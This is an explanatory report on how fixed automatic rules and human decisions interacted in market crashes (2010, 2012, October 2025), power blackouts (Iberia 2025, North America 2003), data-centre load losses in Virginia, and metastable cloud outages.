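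By 2:42 p.m. the Dow was down 3.9%. It then fell another 573 points in five minutes, according to SEC chairman Schapiro's testimony (2010). By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy E-minis had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning, according to a passage from the official report quoted by SpotGamma. At that moment, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

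The seller's program kept running until 2:51. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast while the price was rising as it had while the price was falling. The size of its sales can't by itself explain the crash, because the market could absorb them when enough buyers were present.

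The loss of buyers did more visible damage in individual shares. TraderPlanet reports that some trades took place at a penny or less and others at $100,000. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after unusually large price moves so that people could assess the situation. After that assessment, some firms stayed out of the market or offered to trade only on much worse terms. Human judgement therefore caused part of the loss of liquidity. That judgement was sensible from each firm's point of view, because a trader who can't tell whether a price is real has good reason not to buy.

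The role of high-frequency traders is easy to overstate. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual E-mini trades on 6 May and the three previous days, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These firms had never been in the business of absorbing large, lasting imbalances between sellers and buyers, and they did not do so on 6 May.

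Others have questioned how much blame the official account puts on one seller. Before the pause, the investor made less than half of the net sales by what regulators call fundamental sellers, who intend to hold a position rather than trade in and out of it. Fundamental sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts in total, while fundamental buyers took only 50,000. CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected that the investor's order made up less than 9% of trading during those 20 minutes. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit", and that still seems right.

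The pause came 13 minutes after the sale began, which was long enough for someone watching to notice the falling price and suspend the order. The pause itself lasted five seconds, too short for most people to investigate anything, so it probably worked by letting new buy orders arrive before more sales went through. Although a fixed rule that ignored price helped cause this crash, another fixed rule that responded to price helped end it.

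### 1 August 2012: a machine that lost count

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight Capital's failure to old software. The firm handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to the market.

SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still work without it. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When a technician copied the new code to the eight servers, he missed one. Nobody checked his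 work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

When trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders carrying the flag switched on the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The eighth server had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

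From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Because the account held positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

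Human intervention then made things worse. Knight's technology staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading.

The order router was not reacting to a falling market, and the failure was not the kind of cascade described in the last section. Knight still moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some of the other investors who traded at those prices gained and others lost, but Knight bore the heavy loss.

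The SEC argued that without adequate controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. That is a fair description of what happened, but most of the missing controls were automatic. A program could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, or blocked trades once the firm reached a capital limit, without any human judgement. Staff could also have limited the loss if someone had had the authority to disconnect the router before they found the cause.

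### October 2025: liquidation without asking

The cryptocurrency crash came closest to an automatic fire sale. Most of the trading involved perpetual futures, contracts that never expire and let traders bet on the price of a cryptocurrency without owning it. Traders put up collateral and can take positions many times larger, up to 125 times on some exchanges, according to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025). Chitra works for Gauntlet, a company that advises on risk in cryptocurrency markets.

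Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position that pays off if the price rises. A 10% fall would wipe out her $1,000. To avoid a loss it can't collect, the exchange might close her position automatically after a 9% fall. This is called liquidation. It normally means selling, so it has the same effect on the price as a leveraged fund's sales, but the exchange doesn't ask the trader first.

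If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the position has lost $1,200 and the trader's collateral covers only $1,000. The exchange takes the missing $200 from an insurance fund. If many positions fail at once and the fund runs out, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging, which means it closes the positions of traders who bet correctly and uses some of their profits to cover the shortfall. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), most exchanges rank these traders by their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage, and close the highest-ranked positions first.

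Deleveraging transfers the losing position to the winners at the price where the loser's collateral runs out. The exchange doesn't have to find a buyer, so deleveraging doesn't add to the selling the way liquidation does, and that can help break the spiral. But it can hurt careful traders. Someone who owns $1 million of bitcoin and has a $1 million bet on a falling price is protected against a crash until the exchange closes the bet. After that, she is exposed to any further fall.

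A political decision triggered the crash. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* records that President Trump threatened China with 100% tariffs in a social media post at about 20:50 UTC on 10 October. Prices started to fall within minutes. According to CoinGecko, liquidations peaked at 21:15, with $3.21 billion in a single minute. In *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, insights4vc estimates that 87% of the liquidated positions were bets on rising prices, so most of the forced trading pushed prices down.

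Hyperliquid was the only large exchange to leave a full public record, because it keeps its transactions on a public ledger. Chitra found that Hyperliquid's deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, between 21:16 and 21:27. The designers of deleveraging had expected to use it once in an emergency, but Chitra counts more than 40 uses that evening. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) groups consecutive trades together and counts about 16 rounds.

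According to both papers, Hyperliquid's rule took $45 million to $51.7 million more from profitable traders than necessary. In a simulation with the same data, Chitra and colleagues found that a better algorithm would have reduced the excess to about $3 million. This is evidence for improving the rule rather than returning to human judgement. One reason exchanges avoid human judgement, they write, is that traders who expect managers to spend days deciding who bears the losses may withdraw their money in the meantime and cause a run. Cointelegraph reports that Jeff Yan, Hyperliquid's founder, defended the exchange by saying that it stayed online throughout and ended with no uncollected debts.

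#### The price that the machine used

An exchange needs a price to decide when a trader's collateral has run out. If it used the latest trade on its own market, one panicked sale could trigger many liquidations. Exchanges therefore usually calculate two other prices. The index price is based on trading in the underlying currency across several markets. The mark price is the exchange's own estimate of fair value, and it determines liquidations. The two can diverge under stress, and either can be wrong if its data are wrong.

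Traders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, could also use other tokens as collateral, including USDe, which is designed to stay at $1. On 10 October, USDe fell below $0.66 on Binance. The exchange would then have valued 1,000 USDe of collateral at less than $660, and a trader who had put up that amount might have lost her position even though her bet had not changed. Brave New Coin reports that Binance later added the tokens' redemption value to its price indexes and set a minimum price for the USDe index. Those changes suggest that the earlier rule relied too heavily on the price at which panicked traders were selling.

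Whether this caused the wider crash is disputed. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* argues that it could not have, because the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21, while USDe and two other tokens fell sharply only after 21:36. Galaxy dates the start of USDe's slip to between 21:20 and 21:42, which is compatible with that account. But *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* places the first signs of trouble at about 21:15, and Binance has an obvious interest in the answer. On present evidence, the fall in USDe seems more likely to have added to the damage than to have started the crash.

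Binance admitted to technical problems. It first paid about $283 million to users who had lost money because of the three tokens. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that it then promised another $300 million to users who had suffered forced liquidations. Managers therefore exercised discretion after the crash, when they decided whose losses deserved compensation. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that Changpeng Zhao, the exchange's founder, has called the claim that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched".

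Some of the strangest prices came from orders that people had placed years before. ATOM, a smaller cryptocurrency, fell by as much as 99% on Binance but only 20% to 30% on Coinbase, a rival exchange. Binance blamed old limit orders, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). A limit order to buy sets the highest price the buyer will pay. When the current buyers disappeared, forced sales could reach these old orders, at prices that no longer made sense.

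#### What the $19 billion measures

Most accounts put the total liquidated at about $19 billion. That figure is the size of the positions that exchanges closed, including the borrowed part. Some accounts mistake it for the amount investors lost, and SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's note, describes $19.3 billion as "value destroyed". The trader in the example above would add up to $10,000 to the total but could lose only her $1,000 of collateral. If every position had been ten times its collateral, $19 billion of liquidations would have wiped out about $1.9 billion in collateral. The average leverage is unknown, and people who held cryptocurrencies without borrowing also lost money when prices fell.

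The $19 billion total is plausible but not exact. *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* gives about $9.3 billion for Hyperliquid, $4.3 billion for Bybit and $2.4 billion for Binance, which adds up to $16 billion. The remaining $3 billion could easily have come from other exchanges. But some details don't fit. CoinGecko describes $6.93 billion of liquidations over 40 minutes as about 70% of the total, but it is only 36% of $19 billion.

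The value of all open perpetual futures also shrank by much more than $19 billion. CryptoNewz's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* (2025) reports that it fell by 43% to $123 billion, which implies a drop of about $93 billion. Falling prices account for part of the difference, since the same contracts were worth less, and some traders closed their positions voluntarily. But outsiders can't audit Binance's liquidations as they can Hyperliquid's, so the real total could be higher than $19 billion.

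Traders had about 25 minutes between Trump's post and the heaviest minute of liquidations, enough for those who were awake and watching to reduce their positions or add collateral. After that they had very little chance to do either. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes that exchanges can liquidate a position before its owner can react, and that frozen screens stopped some traders from managing their risk. No single action seems to have ended the fall. Prices on Binance reached their low within half an hour of the first forced sales, and deleveraging on Hyperliquid stopped a few minutes later.

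### Judgement, error and choice

| Event | Earlier human choice | Time in which someone could intervene | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Many funds adopted the same selling rule | Days, including a weekend | Company buybacks, after a futures halt brought brief relief |
| May 2010 | An investor chose a program that ignored price | 13 minutes before the pause | An automatic five-second pause |
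| August 2012 | Knight left old code on its servers and required no second check | 89 minutes of warnings, then 45 minutes of trading | Knight stopped its orders |
| October 2025 | Traders borrowed heavily under automatic liquidation rules | About 25 minutes before the heaviest selling | No single action |

Only the Knight case was a plain software error. The router did something that nobody at the firm would have wanted in any market, so the case gives little support to the argument that rules fail because they can't account for circumstances. It is better evidence of what happens when a fast machine has no effective stop. The technical problems at Binance were also malfunctions, but they were only part of a crash that was also under way on exchanges that worked as designed.

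The 2010 sale is the clearest case of missing judgement. The program followed its specification, but a trader who looked at the price would have had an obvious reason to slow down. In 1987 the selling rule also worked as designed, but people still acted on the model's output, and they lacked the willingness to depart from it more than the opportunity to use judgement. In 2025, the exchanges excluded judgement by design, because they lend to anonymous traders and can't wait for each one to explain why the price will recover. Waiting would have been costly for everyone else if the trader was wrong.

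All four events began with a human choice, but the time between the choice and the damage varied widely. The investor in 2010 chose its program minutes before the damage. Knight had made some of its crucial decisions seven to nine years before, so it had far more time to review them.

The evidence for speed as the cause is strongest for the last minutes of the 2010 fall and for the 2025 liquidations once they were under way. In 1987 it mattered more that so many funds had to sell together, and someone would still have had to recognise Knight's error if it had unfolded more slowly. In three of the cases, investigators or the firms later identified a simple rule as part of the remedy: a limit on Knight's total position, a redemption value in Binance's price index, and a coordinated trading halt after 1987. The investor in 2010 could also have used a program that took account of price.

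## What do blackouts and sudden load losses show about automatic protection in power grids?

Unlike trading on an exchange, a power grid cannot be paused while people work out what has gone wrong. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so engineers leave the first response to automatic devices that follow fixed rules.

### What the devices measure and protect

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Motors may stall if it is too low, and insulation can break down and equipment can burn if it is too high. Voltage differs from place to place, so operators usually have to correct it close to the problem.

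Frequency is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. The large generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is nearly the same across it. When customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and when they use less, it rises.

Reactive power describes the energy that motors, transformers and power lines store in magnetic and electric fields and give back many times a second. This energy does no useful work, but its movement affects the voltage. Engineers say that capacitors "produce" reactive power, which raises the voltage, and coils "absorb" it, which lowers the voltage.

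A long power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. In the talk *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026), an engineer at Imperial College London, explains that the amount a line produces is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a busy line produces 60 units and absorbs 80, for a net absorption of 20. At half the current it still produces 60 but absorbs only 20, for a net production of 40. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

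A protection relay measures one or more of these quantities at its own location. A relay at a solar plant might disconnect the plant if the voltage there stays 10% too high for half a second. This protects the plant's transformer and electronics and costs the owner little more than some lost income. But the relay receives no information about the rest of the grid, so it disconnects the plant whether or not the grid needs its power. Ride-through rules limit this by requiring equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance, which slightly increases the owner's risk but helps keep the plant available when others need it.

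Automatic load shedding protects the grid as a whole. If the frequency falls below a set level, relays cut off blocks of customers so that the remaining plants can supply everyone else. The scheme is designed for a shortage of generation, but the main problem in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was high voltage.

### The half hour before the Iberian blackout

More than 50 million people lost power on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and had many interacting causes.

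Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70% of Spain's electricity. Under Spanish rules they ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated. If such a plant halves its output, it also halves the reactive power it absorbs, even when the voltage is already too high. Conventional plants have regulators that respond to voltage, but according to Bialek only ten conventional plants were providing this control, and few of those were in the south, where much of the solar power was.

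At 12:03, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. This first oscillation lasted until 12:08, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian grid swung against eastern Europe. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines. The oscillations stopped, but each line now carried less power and absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

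People made these decisions, and each had a sensible purpose. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US power research institute EPRI, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current links. Control-room programs that simulate the grid typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch this quickly may be relying on results that no longer match the grid. The operator with the out-of-date voltage meter had the same problem.

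According to EPRI, operators also knew that the south was short of plants that could control voltage. They discussed the shortage in recorded calls and cited the market's merit order, under which the cheapest plants run first, as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't establish whether they thought they had the authority to depart from that order. If they thought they didn't, a market rule had limited their discretion well before any relay acted. EPRI did its review under contract to Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain and have a stake in who is blamed. Endesa also supplied the recordings.

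### From rising voltage to blackout

At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits. The times and amounts below come from ENTSO-E's briefing on its final report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and the detailed summary in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small ones by about 208 MW |
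| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation near Granada disconnects |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberian generators fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects |

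The three large disconnections totaled 2,010 MW. The blackout that followed cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain, according to Digital Substation, and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

Because the plants ran at a fixed power factor, the first fall in their output raised the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for each MW it generates. When the large plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 MVAr less. The high voltage also disconnected some rooftop solar systems, so their owners drew more power from the local network. That further reduced the load on some transmission lines.

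Near Granada, a relay disconnected a transformer because of overvoltage, although the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), below the usual European limit of 420 kV. Albustami and Taha explain that such relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer, which can be too high while the main grid is normal. An operator watching the main grid might therefore have seen no sign of a problem. The disconnection pushed up the voltage elsewhere because the plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 units of reactive power.

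From then on, each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at other plants. The disconnections grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW. This is consistent with a loop gain above 1, but three figures are too few to measure the gain. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, says that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds. The official scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

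ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. According to Power Magazine, some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

But even correct settings would have left little margin between permitted voltages and disconnection. Spain let its 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some could disconnect at the grid's highest permitted voltage.

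It is hard to say how many of the disconnections were premature. Modern Power Systems reports a reading of 435.4 kV at the time of one of the trips at 12:33:16, but the trip may already have affected it. In its first report, in October 2025, the panel could not explain why either of the two substations involved had tripped.

### Did load shedding raise the voltage further?

Disconnecting customers very probably worsened the collapse. Customers' motors and other equipment absorb reactive power, so cutting them off removes that absorption. It also reduces the flow on the lines that served them. Bialek includes both effects in his sequence of the collapse and says that more plants disconnected as a result.

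Other accounts are more cautious. EPRI says that load shedding tends to worsen overvoltage in grids short of voltage control, but presents this as a general observation, not a finding about Spain. ENTSO-E says in its briefing only that load shedding could not stop the blackout because the problem was overvoltage, and lists a further loss of absorption by customers and generators among the steps towards collapse. Albustami and Taha, citing the final report, note that overvoltage was widespread before the shedding began.

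Load shedding therefore didn't start the cascade, and nobody has established how much it contributed. Generators and customers were disconnecting within the same few seconds, so their effects are hard to separate. The records are also incomplete. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that load shedding had worked correctly on its own network, but that it lacked the information to assess load shedding on local networks.

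Keeping customers connected might not have helped either. The frequency was falling because the grid had lost generators, and more demand would have made it fall faster. Load shedding countered the fall in frequency but added to the rise in voltage. The devices worked as specified, but the specification did not cover this situation. A human operator would have had about two seconds to recognise the problem and find a better response.

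### More automation or less?

The blackout supports the view that automatic reactions can turn a manageable disturbance into a collapse. Relays disconnected plants to protect them, which raised the voltage and triggered other relays, all without human approval. If the plants had stayed connected for a few more seconds, they would have kept absorbing reactive power when the grid needed it.

It also supports the view that there was too little automation. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E. The other 42% could have lowered the voltage, but Spanish operators switched reactors by hand and could not decide and act in time. According to Albustami and Taha, the final report found manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. By then, only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage.

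Other countries already switch reactors automatically. EPRI says the French grid operator does so for about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse, although the voltage briefly went too low and too high.

Portugal offers a rough comparison with Spain on the day of the blackout. Bialek says that Portugal requires wind and solar plants to help control voltage automatically, and ENTSO-E recorded no disconnections there until 12:33:18. The collapse of Spain's grid then brought down Portugal's. The two grids differ in other ways, including Portugal's lower voltage limit, so the comparison can't establish how much automatic control helped.

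The panel's simulations are more direct evidence. According to Power Magazine, they indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More heavy spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have delayed the disturbance long enough to keep Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Albustami and Taha also found, in simulations of four standard test grids much simpler than Spain's, that fast changes in reactive power could stop the relays from tripping whenever their method classified such changes as feasible.

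This evidence gives little reason to return the relays' decisions to people. A plant manager near Badajoz had 19 seconds after the Granada trip to learn of it, realise that his own plant was holding the voltage down and decide to risk his equipment. The panel instead made voluntary recommendations for better rules. Plants would respond to the voltage, owners would check their relay settings, operators would automate the reactors, and Spain would keep its grid below 420 kV.

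Human discretion was more useful earlier in the day, when people had time to use it. High voltage had already disconnected some large customers at about 10:30, according to EPRI, and Spain had a history of such problems. Power Magazine reports that the panel found the causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. The collapse was too fast for anyone to improvise, as in Perrow's dilemma, but people could have prepared a better response in advance, because much of the danger was already known.

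#### The separation from France

When the Iberian generators lost synchronism with those in the rest of Europe, power began to surge between the two groups. Relays detected this and disconnected the alternating-current lines to France at 12:33:21. A small area of south-western France lost power briefly, but ENTSO-E reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* says protective devices stopped the loss of synchronism from spreading, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also lists the automatic separation among the things that worked well.

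The fixed rule that separated Spain from France broke a tight coupling, as Perrow recommended. An operator would have had two seconds to decide, too little time to weigh France's interests against Spain's. The rule left Spain and Portugal without help from their neighbours, but EPRI regards separation as essential once two grids are swinging out of control, because otherwise an uncontrolled series of disconnections follows.

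The direct-current line performed less well. Operators had set its controls to send a constant amount of power to France, which made sense at the time, but the line kept exporting for about three more seconds while the Iberian grid ran short of power.

### Data centres that leave the grid

In northern Virginia, the equipment that disconnected belonged to customers. A data centre can keep running when it disconnects from the grid, because its uninterruptible power supply, usually a set of batteries, takes over within a fraction of a second, and diesel generators can start if the trouble lasts. But the grid suddenly has too much generation, so its frequency rises. The voltage also rises, because the lines carry less power.

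On 10 July 2024 a surge-protection device failed on a 230 kV line and caused a lasting short circuit. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes two automatic rules that worked badly together. Under the utility's rule, equipment disconnected the line after a fault and then tried to reconnect it, up to three times from each end. Reconnecting is sensible because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves, but this one persisted and the attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

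The data centres applied the other rule. Their controls counted voltage disturbances and typically switched a site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. This rule is also sensible, since repeated dips suggest that the supply is unreliable and each one strains the batteries. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centres.

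The utility's equipment cleared every fault correctly, and the data centres protected their computers, but nobody had checked how the two protection rules would interact. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the individual parts worked and their interaction caused the failure.

The consequences were mild. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitors. They had time to do this because the loss of load did not set off anything worse.

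#### The second wave of July 2026

The event on 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large, and it included a small cascade. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centres with a combined load of 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to switch.

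Each megawatt that disconnected in the first group therefore caused a further loss of about 0.37 MW. If that ratio had held, a third wave of about 400 MW would have followed, but PJM describes only two. Unlike the funds in the loop-gain formula, relays have thresholds, so their response isn't proportional to the disturbance. The second wave could have been much larger if more sites had been set to disconnect at a slightly lower voltage.

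PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, which matches the fall in its overall load from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, and PJM doesn't explain the difference. Some sites may have reconnected between the waves, or the preliminary figures may be inexact. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in Power Magazine, gives a lower figure of more than 3,000 MW, based on what PJM told Reuters. Its author, Shalin Savalia, designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services.

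Control-room staff ordered power plants to reduce their output and used other equipment to absorb reactive power. They brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the standards allow 30. Automatic governors at power plants also respond to a rise in frequency, so the recovery was not entirely manual. Still, human operators recovered well from a shock that automatic devices had caused, and the grid had enough slack for them to take nine minutes.

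Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. Moving to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive, so its owner has good reason to set the controls cautiously. Companies then copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites came to react alike. This directly supports the claim that uniform automation causes herding, although the evidence is one engineer's knowledge of the industry, not a comparison of settings.

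Requiring a person to reconnect a site has mixed effects. In 2024, it kept load off the grid for hours after the fault had cleared. But NERC warns that large blocks of load could cause trouble if they all came back at once. Automatic reconnection without coordination might cause a second sudden change in load, so NERC wants utilities and data centres to agree on how fast load may return.

#### NERC's alert

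On 4 May 2026, eleven weeks before the second event, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, calling for "essential actions" on data centres and other computing loads. According to Savalia, the alert asks grid planners to collect the settings of each site's backup supply and protective devices, the voltage and timing at which the site reconnects, and how fast its load can rise or fall. Planners need a site's settings to predict when it will disconnect from the grid. They had until 3 August to respond.

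Collecting these settings doesn't change them. On 16 July, six days before the event, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for these loads by the end of the year. But PJM expects minimum ride-through requirements only in a later set, in 2027. Texas's requirements took effect sooner, on 1 August 2026. Wind and solar plants had earlier had the same problem, with controls that disconnected them during minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

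### August 2003: time to act, but no alarm

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, people had much more time to intervene. Early that afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without its operators noticing. Between about 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies telephoned about signs of trouble, but the operators still believed that their grid was in reasonable shape. The joint US-Canadian inquiry concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout, but nobody did so.

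Shortly before 4:06 p.m., a relay disconnected another major line, which was overloaded but had no short circuit. The line's high current and low voltage had together met the relay's criteria for a distant fault. Other relays then disconnected lines and power plants across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and within about seven minutes some 50 million people had lost power.

Relays spread both this outage and the one in Spain, but the operators faced different obstacles. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers and about an hour to do it, but they did not know it was necessary because their alarm had failed. Their discretion was of little use without that automatic system. In the last minute before Spain's blackout, operators would have had too little time to connect the reactors even with a perfect alarm.

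### AI in the control room

The relays, load-shedding schemes, power-factor controls and data centres' disturbance counters in these events all followed fixed rules. Investigators attribute none of the decisions to a learning algorithm or an AI agent. Some of the data centres may have been running AI models, but those models did not control the switches that disconnected the sites from the grid.

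Most of the control-room tools that EPRI describes are simulations that calculate what would happen if a line or power plant failed and warn the operator, who decides what to do. EPRI could not establish which of these tools Spain's operators were using on the day of the blackout, or whether the tools gave any warning. Grid companies also use learning algorithms to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. Those forecasts can influence which plants run, but people and fixed market rules still determine the choice. Public accounts don't cover everything that operators are trying out, so AI may have a larger role in some control rooms.

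An AI adviser might have helped in Spain before 12:32 if it had predicted that reconnecting lines and disconnecting reactors would leave the grid exposed to a rapid rise in voltage. Albustami and Taha propose a tool for this purpose that uses equations for the grid and its relays rather than a learning algorithm. Any advice in the last 38 seconds would have come too late. The grid lacked equipment that would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, and a fixed rule is enough to control such equipment.

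## What part did automation play in large cloud and network outages?

The data centres that dropped off the grid in Virginia house the kind of machines behind cloud services, which let companies rent computing power over the internet instead of running their own servers. As on the grid, the first response to a failure follows fixed rules. These rules work well when a few machines break, but when many have problems at once, the rules can remove capacity that customers still need or give the remaining machines more work than they can handle.

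A health check is a test message that a program sends to each server every few seconds. If a server doesn't answer properly, the program stops sending it customers' requests. Automatic failover moves those requests to other machines, sometimes in another building.

Suppose ten servers share 850 requests a second and each can handle 100 a second. If one breaks, the other nine take about 94 each and customers notice nothing. If two break, the remaining eight face about 106 each. They slow down and fail their health checks, and an automated program removes them one after another, although they are only overloaded. *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, from a university course, calls this a "killer health check". An engineer looking at all ten servers would probably leave the slow ones running.

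When a program gets no answer, it automatically sends its request again. This helps if the first message was lost, but adds load if the system is already overloaded. Automatic updates can spread a fault to every machine before anyone has seen what it does to the first one.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes metastable failures, a class of outages in which a trigger overloads a system and the overload persists after the trigger has gone.

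Automatic retries can keep a service overloaded after a fault ends. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Customers' programs wait one second for an answer before retrying, up to twice per request. A fault stops the service for five seconds. By the time it restarts, 9,600 requests are waiting, including the retries, and the service needs almost ten seconds to work through them.

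New requests join the back of the queue, so their answers also arrive too late. The programs treat these requests as failed and send each one twice more, so 800 new requests a second become 2,400. The service can handle only 1,000 a second, so the queue keeps growing while the servers work at full speed on requests the programs have already given up on.

After a half-second fault, only 400 requests would have been waiting, so the answers would have arrived in time and the service would have caught up within two seconds. Retries add load that causes more retries, much as forced sales in a falling market cause more forced sales, but here the feedback starts only once the queue is long enough to make answers late.

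To end the failure, engineers have to limit new requests to fewer than about 333 a second. The service can then shorten the queue even if each request is sent three times. Once answers arrive on time again, the retries stop and the service can safely take all 800 new requests a second. The example assumes that the servers take requests in order and don't discard those whose senders have given up.

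*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains why companies run services in such a vulnerable state. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of ready answers, deals with 90% of them. This saves a lot of money, but if the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle.

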